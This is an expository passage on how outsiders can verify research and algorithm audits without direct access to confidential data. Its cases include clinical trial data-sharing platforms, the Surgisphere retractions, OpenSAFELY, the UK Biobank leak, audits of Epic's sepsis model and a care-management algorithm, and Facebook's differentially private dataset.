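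An application to YODA resembles a small grant proposal. Applicants list the investigators and their funding, the trials and variables they want, and the outcomes they will study, and they describe their statistical plan and how they will publish. They also complete training on the data use agreement. Ross reports that about a quarter of requests needed scientific revision. YODA posts the proposals and its decisions, so outsiders can see what it turned down.

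Approved YODA users work on a secure platform. Vivli offers a secure research environment with R, Python and other standard software, and allows downloads for some studies (Vivli, 2024). This should be far easier to use than the periscope. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* requires researchers to tell the company and regulators about safety concerns as soon as they find them, and to publish in a journal within a year of finishing the analysis. AI companies often keep more control over what outside evaluators publish.

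For CSDR proposals submitted in 2021, the mean time from submission to access was 5.5 months, but this figure covers only four proposals.

Very few users set out to check the original result. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) cites 88 publications based on data from the three platforms, of which only three were reanalyses, including the Study 329 paper. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* cites a review in which 2 of 172 requests to a US government repository of heart, lung and blood studies were for reproduction. Most researchers use shared data to ask new questions, perhaps because journals and employers reward new findings more than confirmations.

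### How often the data arrive, and how often the results hold

In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) requested the data behind 37 trials from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that required authors to share data, and tried to recalculate the main results. According to the review *The academic impact of Open Science*, the team obtained usable data for 17 trials (46%) and reproduced the results of 14, with substantial effort and help from the original authors.

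Weaker journal policies lead to less data sharing. In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) examined 487 trials published in three leading medical journals that required only a data-sharing statement. In 334 articles, the authors said they would share data, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website.

Siebert and colleagues sampled 62 trials that mattered more to patients, the main studies behind new medicines approved in the European Union from 2017 to 2019. They received data for 10 (16%), after a median wait of 253 days. Of the 52 trials for which they received no data, 40 belonged to companies with data-sharing policies. Companies most often explained that a follow-up study was still running. They also cited confidentiality or a lack of scientific merit, but raised patient privacy for only one trial.

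The team reproduced the main conclusions of all ten trials. For five, it first had to consult the original analysis plan to resolve differences. De-identification caused some of the difficulty. One company had deleted patients' body weights and confirmed that even its own code would not exactly reproduce the published figures from the anonymized data.

Naudet's group then sampled 62 trials from the three platforms. By 2022 it had agreement to share data for 90% of them, but by the time it withdrew its requests in early 2024 it had reanalyzed only 21. These were all six trials from YODA and 15 of the 33 from Vivli, with none of the 22 from CSDR. In *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, Naudet blames slow contracts, the pandemic and delays in the peer review of the group's plan. The first statistician reproduced 18 of the 21 trials, and a second had yet to check the other three.

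When trial data are available, re-analysis therefore usually confirms the original results, as it did for 14 of 17, 10 of 10 and 18 of 21 trials. This suggests that the calculations are usually sound, but companies with doubtful results may be less willing to share their data. The studies also checked the trials' main outcomes, and nobody compared the datasets with the clinicians' forms. They would not normally have found side effects that were missing from the datasets because nobody had copied them from the forms, as happened in Study 329.

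### The fear of hostile reanalysis

Companies worry that a careless outsider will find a false safety problem and frighten patients off a useful drug, or that a hostile one will search the data for material to use in court. Academic researchers are also somewhat reluctant to share data. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of trial researchers were willing to share data for a study combining several trials, but only 73% for a reanalysis of their own trial.

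Two members of the Study 329 team had conflicts of interest that would have worried a company's lawyers, and both disclosed them. David Healy was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyze company documents for a class action over the same trial. A strict conflict-of-interest rule might have excluded them, but people rarely spend a thousand hours on someone else's trial unless they already suspect a problem. The team's method protected against bias better than such a rule would have. The team followed the company's own protocol, coded events without knowing which drug each patient had received, and published the coding so that others could challenge it.

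YODA's first decade gives little support to the fear. Ross reports no false safety findings that disrupted care, no breaches of patient privacy and no use of the data in litigation, and says that replications supported the original studies. Johnson & Johnson funds YODA and Ross helps run it, so neither is disinterested. The record is also weak evidence about hostile reanalysis if hardly anyone has attempted one.

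Registering an analysis plan in advance makes it harder to search the data for an embarrassing result. Siebert and colleagues had a journal review and accept their plan before they requested any data, partly to answer doubts about its merit. Pfizer still refused access to one trial for insufficient scientific merit, while YODA approved requests under the same plan. However, a registered plan cannot cover every oddity that might turn up in 77,000 pages.

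An independent panel keeps a company from judging its critics' requests for data, but the company can still decide which trials the panel may consider. By September 2022, researchers had asked CSDR's member companies about 1,791 trials not on CSDR's list, and the companies had turned down 1,034. Vivli's contributors can also refuse a project as outside their policies. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* (2026) shows that, on these grounds, Regeneron refused a proposed reanalysis of major cancer trials and Boehringer Ingelheim refused a study of how easily someone could re-identify patients in anonymized trial data.

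## Surgisphere and OpenSAFELY: two ways of keeping patient records closed

GSK let its critics read the Study 329 records, though only through an awkward remote screen. In the spring of 2020, two groups published influential findings about COVID-19 from patient records that outsiders could not download. Surgisphere, a company in Illinois, supplied the data for papers in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and both journals retracted them on 4 June. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built OpenSAFELY, a platform for analyzing English health records that is still in use.

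### A database nobody else could open

The first Surgisphere paper appeared in the *New England Journal* on 1 May 2020 and drew on 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals. It examined whether two common types of blood pressure drug affected patients with COVID-19, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020). The *Lancet* paper followed three weeks later, with 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It found that the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine did not help COVID-19 patients and might harm them. The World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trials because of these findings, as the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates* notes.

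The published tables alone were enough to make readers suspicious. ContagionLive's *Surgisphere's Hydroxychloroquine Data Under Intense Scrutiny* reported that clinicians and researchers doubted that the company could have assembled so much data so quickly. More than 100 signed an open letter organized by the statistician James Watson. They pointed out that patients' characteristics barely differed between continents. If the African figures were right, hospitals with detailed electronic records had treated about a quarter of the continent's known cases and recorded 40% of its deaths. The hydroxychloroquine paper named no hospitals, and its authors had shared no code.

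*The Guardian* found that the study counted 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, but the whole country had recorded only 67 by then. Surgisphere replied that it had listed an Asian hospital as Australian by mistake. Seven hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney told the newspaper they had no role in the database.

A misfiled hospital could have explained one wrong number, and someone with the records could have checked this explanation in an afternoon. Three of the four *Lancet* authors, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, commissioned an independent review with the consent of the fourth, Surgisphere's founder Sapan Desai. The reviewers were to find out where the data came from, confirm that the database was complete, and repeat the analysis.

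The reviewers never started because Surgisphere refused to send them the full dataset, its client contracts, or the full report of an audit against an international standard. It said the transfer would breach its client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". The *New England Journal* retracted the other paper the same day. Its notice added that not all of the authors had been given access to the raw data. Some of them therefore could not have checked the results themselves.

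Surgisphere's explanation had some basis, since hospitals do forbid companies to pass on patient records. Research Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues* reported that the company had already cited its data use agreements when critics first complained. But only one of the three things Surgisphere withheld consisted of patient records. The contracts would have shown which hospitals took part, and a reviewer could have telephoned a few of them. Surgisphere could also have invited the reviewers to work on its own computers, much as GSK did with Study 329.

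The retractions show that nobody outside the company could establish that the records existed, but they do not prove that anyone invented them. The day after the retractions, the large British trial RECOVERY announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths in hospital patients. This agreed with part of the *Lancet* paper's conclusion, but replicating a study's conclusion does not show that the study had any data behind it.

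### Running code on records the researcher never sees

OpenSAFELY's first study, published in *Nature*, covered about 17 million adults and examined which were most likely to die of COVID-19. Like Surgisphere, the OpenSAFELY team could not hand out the patient records. The team built a system in which researchers send their code to where the records are held.

Suppose a team wants to know whether people with severe asthma were more likely to die of COVID-19. It first defines the dataset it needs, including which patients, diagnoses and dates to use, in a query language called ehrQL. The software then generates random dummy records that match this definition, as described in *What is OpenSAFELY?* by the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform. The team writes its statistical code in R, Python or Stata and tests it on the dummy records until it runs without errors.

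The team then submits the code through OpenSAFELY's jobs site, and the platform runs it automatically inside a secure environment that holds the real records. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) says the platform also logs what each job did, who requested it and when, and that anyone can follow this log on a live dashboard.

The results, mostly tables and charts, stay on the secure server at first. Researchers view them there through a tool called Airlock and request the release of the ones they need. Trained staff check each requested file for anything that could reveal facts about an individual.

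A harmless-looking table can fail this check. One table might show 412 asthma patients in a town, 31 of whom died, while another that excludes people over 90 shows 411 patients and 30 deaths. A reader can subtract one from the other and learn that the town's only asthma patient over 90 has died, and a neighbor may know who that was. The checker can ask the team to round the figures or hide small ones and resubmit. Checkers aim to respond within seven days and are often faster, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023).

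OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* explains that files released from the server are at first visible only to people with permission for that project, and pass through a draft stage before publication. A member of OpenSAFELY's staff told the software conference organizer GOTO that researchers can also keep their code private until they publish a paper. Before then, an outsider can see from the log that a job ran but may be unable to read the code it ran.

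The platform can now run code on the records of about 58 million people, nearly everyone registered with a general practitioner (GP) in England. It began with COVID-19 research, and the Bennett Institute (2025) now lists work on antibiotic resistance and a randomized trial among its uses.

Researchers apply with a specific project, which NHS England, the body that runs the health service, must approve. According to *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice to patients from the GP surgery Clifton Rise Family Practice, they must follow national standards for ethical review and pass a course in handling sensitive data before they can view results on the secure server. Approved newcomers get a "co-pilot", a member of staff who helps them use the system. Admission is therefore narrower than under MIMIC's credentialed download, and a critic who wants to rerun a published OpenSAFELY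 study must get their own project approved.

### The copies that left UK Biobank

Output checking requires staff and slows research, so a data owner may be tempted to skip it. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, had not yet introduced output checking when participants' records appeared for sale online in April 2026.

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download de-identified records under a contract that required them to delete their copies when the project ended. It opened a cloud platform in 2021, mainly because whole-genome data were too large for most researchers to download and store. In 2024 it made the platform the default for all data, with a few exemptions. By then, it had allowed about 1,500 institutions to take copies. Some 700 institutions with expired contracts have never confirmed that they deleted theirs, according to the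 oversight committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June.

Some of the copies leaked when researchers published their code, as scientific journals encourage them to do. During 2025, a growing number of UK Biobank users uploaded participants' data along with their code. *The Guardian* reported dozens of such exposures in March 2026. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes one file that held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. The committee concluded that the remedy was to leave researchers with no data to upload. OpenSAFELY's users can publish their whole project folder with much less risk, because the only patient records in it are randomly generated.

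The data offered for sale in April were different, because UK Biobank believes they came from the new platform. On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings that mentioned it or similar databases. Nearly all offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records, and one described data on all 500,000 participants. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything.

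The platform stopped users from downloading files that UK Biobank had supplied, but let them download files they had made themselves, since researchers need to take their results away. Someone could alter a table of participants, save it as a result and download it. Training and the contract prohibited this, but nobody inspected the files. In two of the three cases, the hospitals said that a person who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account, which vetting the registered researchers could not have prevented. In the third, UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the listing to one hospital's project but the dataset to another project, and has no clear explanation for the mismatch. The committee warned that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts, which it had little chance to verify.

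UK Biobank could trace leaked records to particular projects by comparing them with its own files, which many data owners could not do. But its monitoring had missed every listing, and the committee's independent risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have learned of the sale without the tip.

It is hard to judge how much harm the leaks did. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years of data sharing in which someone re-identified a participant without that participant's help. This is weak reassurance, because people who identified someone for their own purposes would be unlikely to announce it, and the committee itself said that hard evidence on the risk was lacking. By 22 May, only 276 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed it. Many more were upset to learn of the sale from the news.

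UK Biobank shut its research platform on 23 April, cut off analyses that were still running, and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), chief executive Rory Collins later announced a phased return from September and said that users would at first be unable to download any results. On 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that an outside firm had confirmed the platform's security but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening.

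For more than six months, nobody could use the platform to check a published result. Projects that still held older downloads, about 1,200 of them in April, were allowed to keep using those copies. These were the copies the committee most wanted to eliminate, but using them did not depend on UK Biobank keeping its platform open. An AI auditor whose evidence is stored on a company's server also risks losing access, and the company may have less reason than a charity to restore it.

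The committee said the platform should not reopen without output checks. Nearly 5,000 researchers use it each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank plans to start with limited manual checks and to have an automated system that uses AI to inspect files by early 2027. That system could delay a legitimate researcher by mistaking a large table of genetic results for a table of participants, or make the opposite mistake and let out another copy of participants' data.

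### What a public log can catch

A log of every run makes it harder to hide the analyses that did not work. If the asthma team tried 20 definitions of "severe" and none of them had any real link to death, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

provided that the tests were independent. Definitions that share most of their patients are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be well above 5%. A paper that presents only the successful definition looks just like a paper by a team that tried one. With the log and the successive versions of the code, a reader can tell them apart. The number of runs proves little by itself, because teams also rerun code to fix a typing mistake or redraw a chart.

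The log also timestamps the code, which would show whether an outcome was in the analysis before the first results came back. The Study 329 critics could not check when the company had chosen its favorable outcomes because they never obtained the analysis plan.

Once the code is public, an outsider can find a missing diagnosis code, an unreported age limit, or a model that adjusts for the wrong variable. Johnson and colleagues had the MIMIC records but usually lacked the code. OpenSAFELY's readers can see exactly how a study selected its patients, but they need an approved project to count those patients, and even then the records may have changed since the original run.

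Faults in the source records do not show up in the log. In the first months of the pandemic, many people who were ill at home never got a test, and their GP records contain no sign of infection. Code that treats these people as uninfected will run without errors, no matter how many teams run it.

The platform's privacy protection also makes such faults harder for researchers to notice, because they cannot read through the original records as the Study 329 team did. At a meeting recorded in the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), a participant objected that patient data are messy and that researchers need to look at individual events to judge their quality. OpenSAFELY's side agreed that the data were messy, but said that its stand-in records were dummy data and not really synthetic, meaning that they do not imitate the patterns in the real ones.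 If some surgeries entered weights in pounds instead of kilograms, the dummy records would not show it. A team that suspected the problem could request a table of implausible weights, but without that suspicion it would probably never find out, whereas someone scrolling through real records might spot the error by accident.

An AI company could keep the same kind of log for its safety tests, so that readers could see whether a published score came from the only run or the best of forty. But readers would have to trust whoever kept the log, since Surgisphere, for example, could have published a log of runs on a database that did not exist.

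OpenSAFELY's log is more believable because no single party controls everything behind it. GP surgeries create the records, software companies store them, NHS England approves the projects, and separate research teams run their own code and would notice if the records were missing. At Surgisphere, one company held the data and did the analysis, and its founder was an author of both papers. Both sources had good reason to keep their patients' records confidential, and both did. Outsiders could still confirm that OpenSAFELY's records existed and read the code that analyzed them, but they had to trust Surgisphere about both its records and its analysis.

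## Two audits of hospital algorithms on records that could not be shared

OpenSAFELY's users can run code on records they never see, but few hospitals offer outsiders anything similar. Anyone auditing an algorithm used at a hospital usually has to work there or find a partner who does. Two American teams did so. One examined a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care, in 2019, and the other examined a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 2021. Neither team could release its patients' records, so readers needed another way to check the results.

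### Equal scores, unequal illness

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help decide which patients to enroll. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital.

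The hospital's data included the algorithm's scores, the insurance claims they were based on, and medical records that showed how ill the patients were. The team linked these for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. It contacted the algorithm's manufacturer only after finishing the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what it could report.

The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. To see how this affected enrollment, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

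The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching a clinic, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An auditor would have needed the medical records to find the bias, because the scores and costs alone showed little sign of it.

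The team then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. These results are a better guide than the simulation to what a new target could achieve, because the simulation picked patients by their actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance.

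After seeing the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The replication is persuasive because the manufacturer had good reason to hope for a different result. However, readers cannot examine the national dataset either, so they cannot check the 84% figure themselves.

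### An artificial copy of the records

Obermeyer and colleagues published their code with a synthetic dataset, a file of artificial patients that, unlike OpenSAFELY's dummy records, imitates the real data. They made it with synthpop, a free R package. The LMU Open Science Center's *Generating synthetic data in R using synthpop* explains how to use it. Such software models how the variables in the real records relate to one another, usually one variable at a time, and then draws new patients from those patterns. One artificial patient might be a 58-year-old Black woman with four chronic conditions and a score just below the cutoff, although no such woman was in the hospital's records.

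With the code and the synthetic file, a reader can run the whole analysis, see how the authors grouped patients and set the cutoffs, and check the calculations for mistakes. A reader can also try a different cutoff to get a rough idea of whether the result would still hold.

None of this confirms that the real records showed the gap. The authors made the synthetic file from their own data, so any errors in those data, such as missing diagnoses, would carry over. Surgisphere could also have released a file and described it as a synthetic copy of its database, whether or not the database existed.

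Synthetic data are also unreliable for questions their makers did not have in mind. If the software did not reproduce the wider gap among older women with kidney disease, a reader who looked for it might wrongly conclude that it did not exist.

How closely synthetic data match the original depends on the method and the analysis. In *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?*, Kapar, Günther and colleagues repeated published health studies on synthetic data from a method based on decision trees, and their results closely matched the originals. But Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024) warn in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* that data from neural-network generators can introduce considerable bias and imprecision. Only someone with the real records can tell how good a synthetic copy is, so its best use may be to prepare an analysis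 that the original team then runs on the real data, if it is willing. A more faithful copy is not always better, because one that reproduced every detail would expose the patients it was meant to protect.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Its first sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula that scored each patient from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By 2021, some 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

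One of them was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The hospital ran the model on its own patients, so its database held both the scores and a record of who later developed sepsis. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the university could compare the two without data or permission from Epic. They published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

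The team examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, so even staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Staff who responded to every alert and looked for sepsis within the next four hours would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's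 Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The alerts would have been more useful if they had come before doctors noticed the sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients, 7% of the total, who had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered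 to patients. The care-management algorithm had a similar flaw, since its developer also trained the model on something easy to find in the records instead of on the illness itself.

Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that a threshold of 6 suited a team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also could not explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, although Michigan had chosen its threshold from the range Epic suggested.

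Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. This access helps a hospital's own analysts but not an outside researcher. In Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, Singh said that a confidential information sheet is hard to trust without independent evaluation because the developer alone decides what goes into it.

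### Why another hospital may get a different answer

In later evaluations, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. These results could all be correct, even though they seem to contradict each other.

Hospitals have different patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a 2023 comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The number of false alarms also depends on how common sepsis is. If a model flags a share $s$ of sepsis cases and correctly leaves alone a share $c$ of other patients, and a share $p$ of all patients develop sepsis, then the proportion of flagged patients who really develop it is

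$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

At Michigan, sensitivity ($s$) was 0.33, specificity ($c$) was 0.83 and prevalence ($p$) was 0.066, so 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. At a hospital where only 2% of patients developed sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would lower that share to about 4%, and clinicians would have to evaluate 26 flagged patients, rather than eight, to find one case.

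An audit's result depends on how the auditors define the condition and which patients they include. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's revised model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. The same scores had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The choice of patients made a larger difference. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a model can easily tell most of those patients from someone with sepsis.

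The result also depends on whether the auditor counts patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Taking the highest relevant score for each patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking every hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to clinicians' experience because they see a series of alerts.

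An audit repeated later can produce a different result, even at the same hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reports that alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

### How the findings held up

The criticism of the first model has largely held up. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study in which the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combines outside evaluations of several Epic models. TechTarget reports that the review covered 22 studies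 and 2.3 million patients, and that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, close to Michigan's 0.63.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses many decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and Singh returned to test it with researchers at other hospitals in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), running both versions on the same 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results were broadly consistent with the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the team counted only scores from before clinicians first suspected sepsis.

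False alarms remain a problem, since only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. The AUROCs may be somewhat too high, because the new model was already sending alerts to clinicians. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and their AUROC of 0.89 under the same basic definition falls within the range of the other four systems.

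An editorial published with the 2021 audit warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models themselves. Hospitals can still check Epic's model, because auditors need only the scores and the outcomes to measure accuracy, however complicated the model is. To explain a model's errors, they need to know more about it. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the errors of the algorithm they audited because they knew it was designed to predict cost.

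By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, according to Epic, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### The same protocol at four health systems

The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study agreed on a definition of sepsis, a way of choosing patients and a set of measurements. Each then analyzed its own records, and the team combined only the results. No patient data moved between sites, so nobody needed a data use agreement to receive another hospital's records.

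| Health system | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Because the definitions match, differences between the rows are more likely to reflect the hospitals than the auditors' choices. This is an advantage over averaging separately designed studies, as Patel and colleagues did. The table is also useful to hospital managers because it shows that Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

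A shared protocol does not remove every difference between sites. The revised model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the team left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before their blood count was available. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory, probably in part because some hospitals run the test faster. Each site had also retrained the model on its own patients, so the four sites were not testing exactly the same model. Any flaw in the shared definition of sepsis would also affect every site. All four, for example, would have overlooked patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

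Outsiders still cannot reproduce any row of the table without that hospital's records. But any other hospital that runs the model can replicate the study on its own patients, without asking Epic or the original authors. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested a sepsis model from Duke University in the emergency departments of another health system. If a replication failed, the new hospital's patients might be the cause, and several more hospitals with similar patients would have to run the protocol to find out.

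The same approach would work for a chatbot that several hospitals use to summarize patients' stays. Each hospital could have its own doctors follow a shared set of instructions to check a random sample of summaries for missing drug allergies, and publish only the error rate. The hospitals would have to run their audits at about the same time, because the company could change the model between audits.

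## Social media data: the Meta election studies and the EU's vetted researchers

Michigan's researchers could audit Epic's sepsis model without Epic's help because their own hospital held the scores and the patients' records. Nobody outside Facebook has a comparable record of what its users see and do, so anyone who wants to measure Facebook's effect on politics needs either the company's cooperation or a law that compels it to share data. American academics have worked with the company twice, first on a dataset of shared links and then on experiments during the 2020 presidential election. The European Union has since passed a law that requires the company to share data with vetted researchers.

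### A dataset with noise added

Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, two American academics, founded Social Science One in 2018 to arrange research partnerships with companies. In February 2020 it announced the release of data on 38 million web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available for Academic Research* (2020). The data show how many users viewed, clicked, liked or shared each link. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) lists breakdowns by month, country, age, gender and, for Americans, political leaning as judged from the pages they followed.

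The terms were generous. Under an earlier, smaller version, academics needed Social Science One to approve their projects, and neither it nor Facebook could restrict what they published (Poynter, 2019). Facebook (2020) said it had spent more than $11 million on the work over two years and assigned more than 20 full-time staff to it. But the company's lawyers strongly influenced the form of the data. Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* explains that the consortium accepted a technique called differential privacy to comply with Facebook's interpretation of privacy law.

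Differential privacy limits how much a published figure can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be the procedure that adds the noise. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

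A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose three young women in Malta clicked a link in March 2019, and the data owner sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.5. A standard method adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of $1/\varepsilon = 2$. The published count might be 5 or −1. A neighbor who knows that two of the women clicked may wonder about the third. Any published number is at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely if she clicked as if she didn't. If the neighbor thought it 50% likely before seeing the count, the count cannot raise that estimate above about 62%.

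Facebook used a version of differential privacy that protects single actions, as Messing and colleagues note, so it offers less protection to someone who clicked hundreds of links than to someone who clicked one. Social Science One wrote that the noise "guarantees" that nobody can reidentify people in the data. This is too strong, because differential privacy limits but does not eliminate what an attacker can learn.

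The noise added to protect privacy makes the data less precise. In the example, its standard deviation is 2.8, almost as large as the true count of 3. If a researcher adds up 100 such groups, the true total is 300, but the standard deviation grows only to about 28, or 9% of the total, because many of the errors cancel out. The dataset therefore suits questions about whole countries better than questions about small groups or obscure links.

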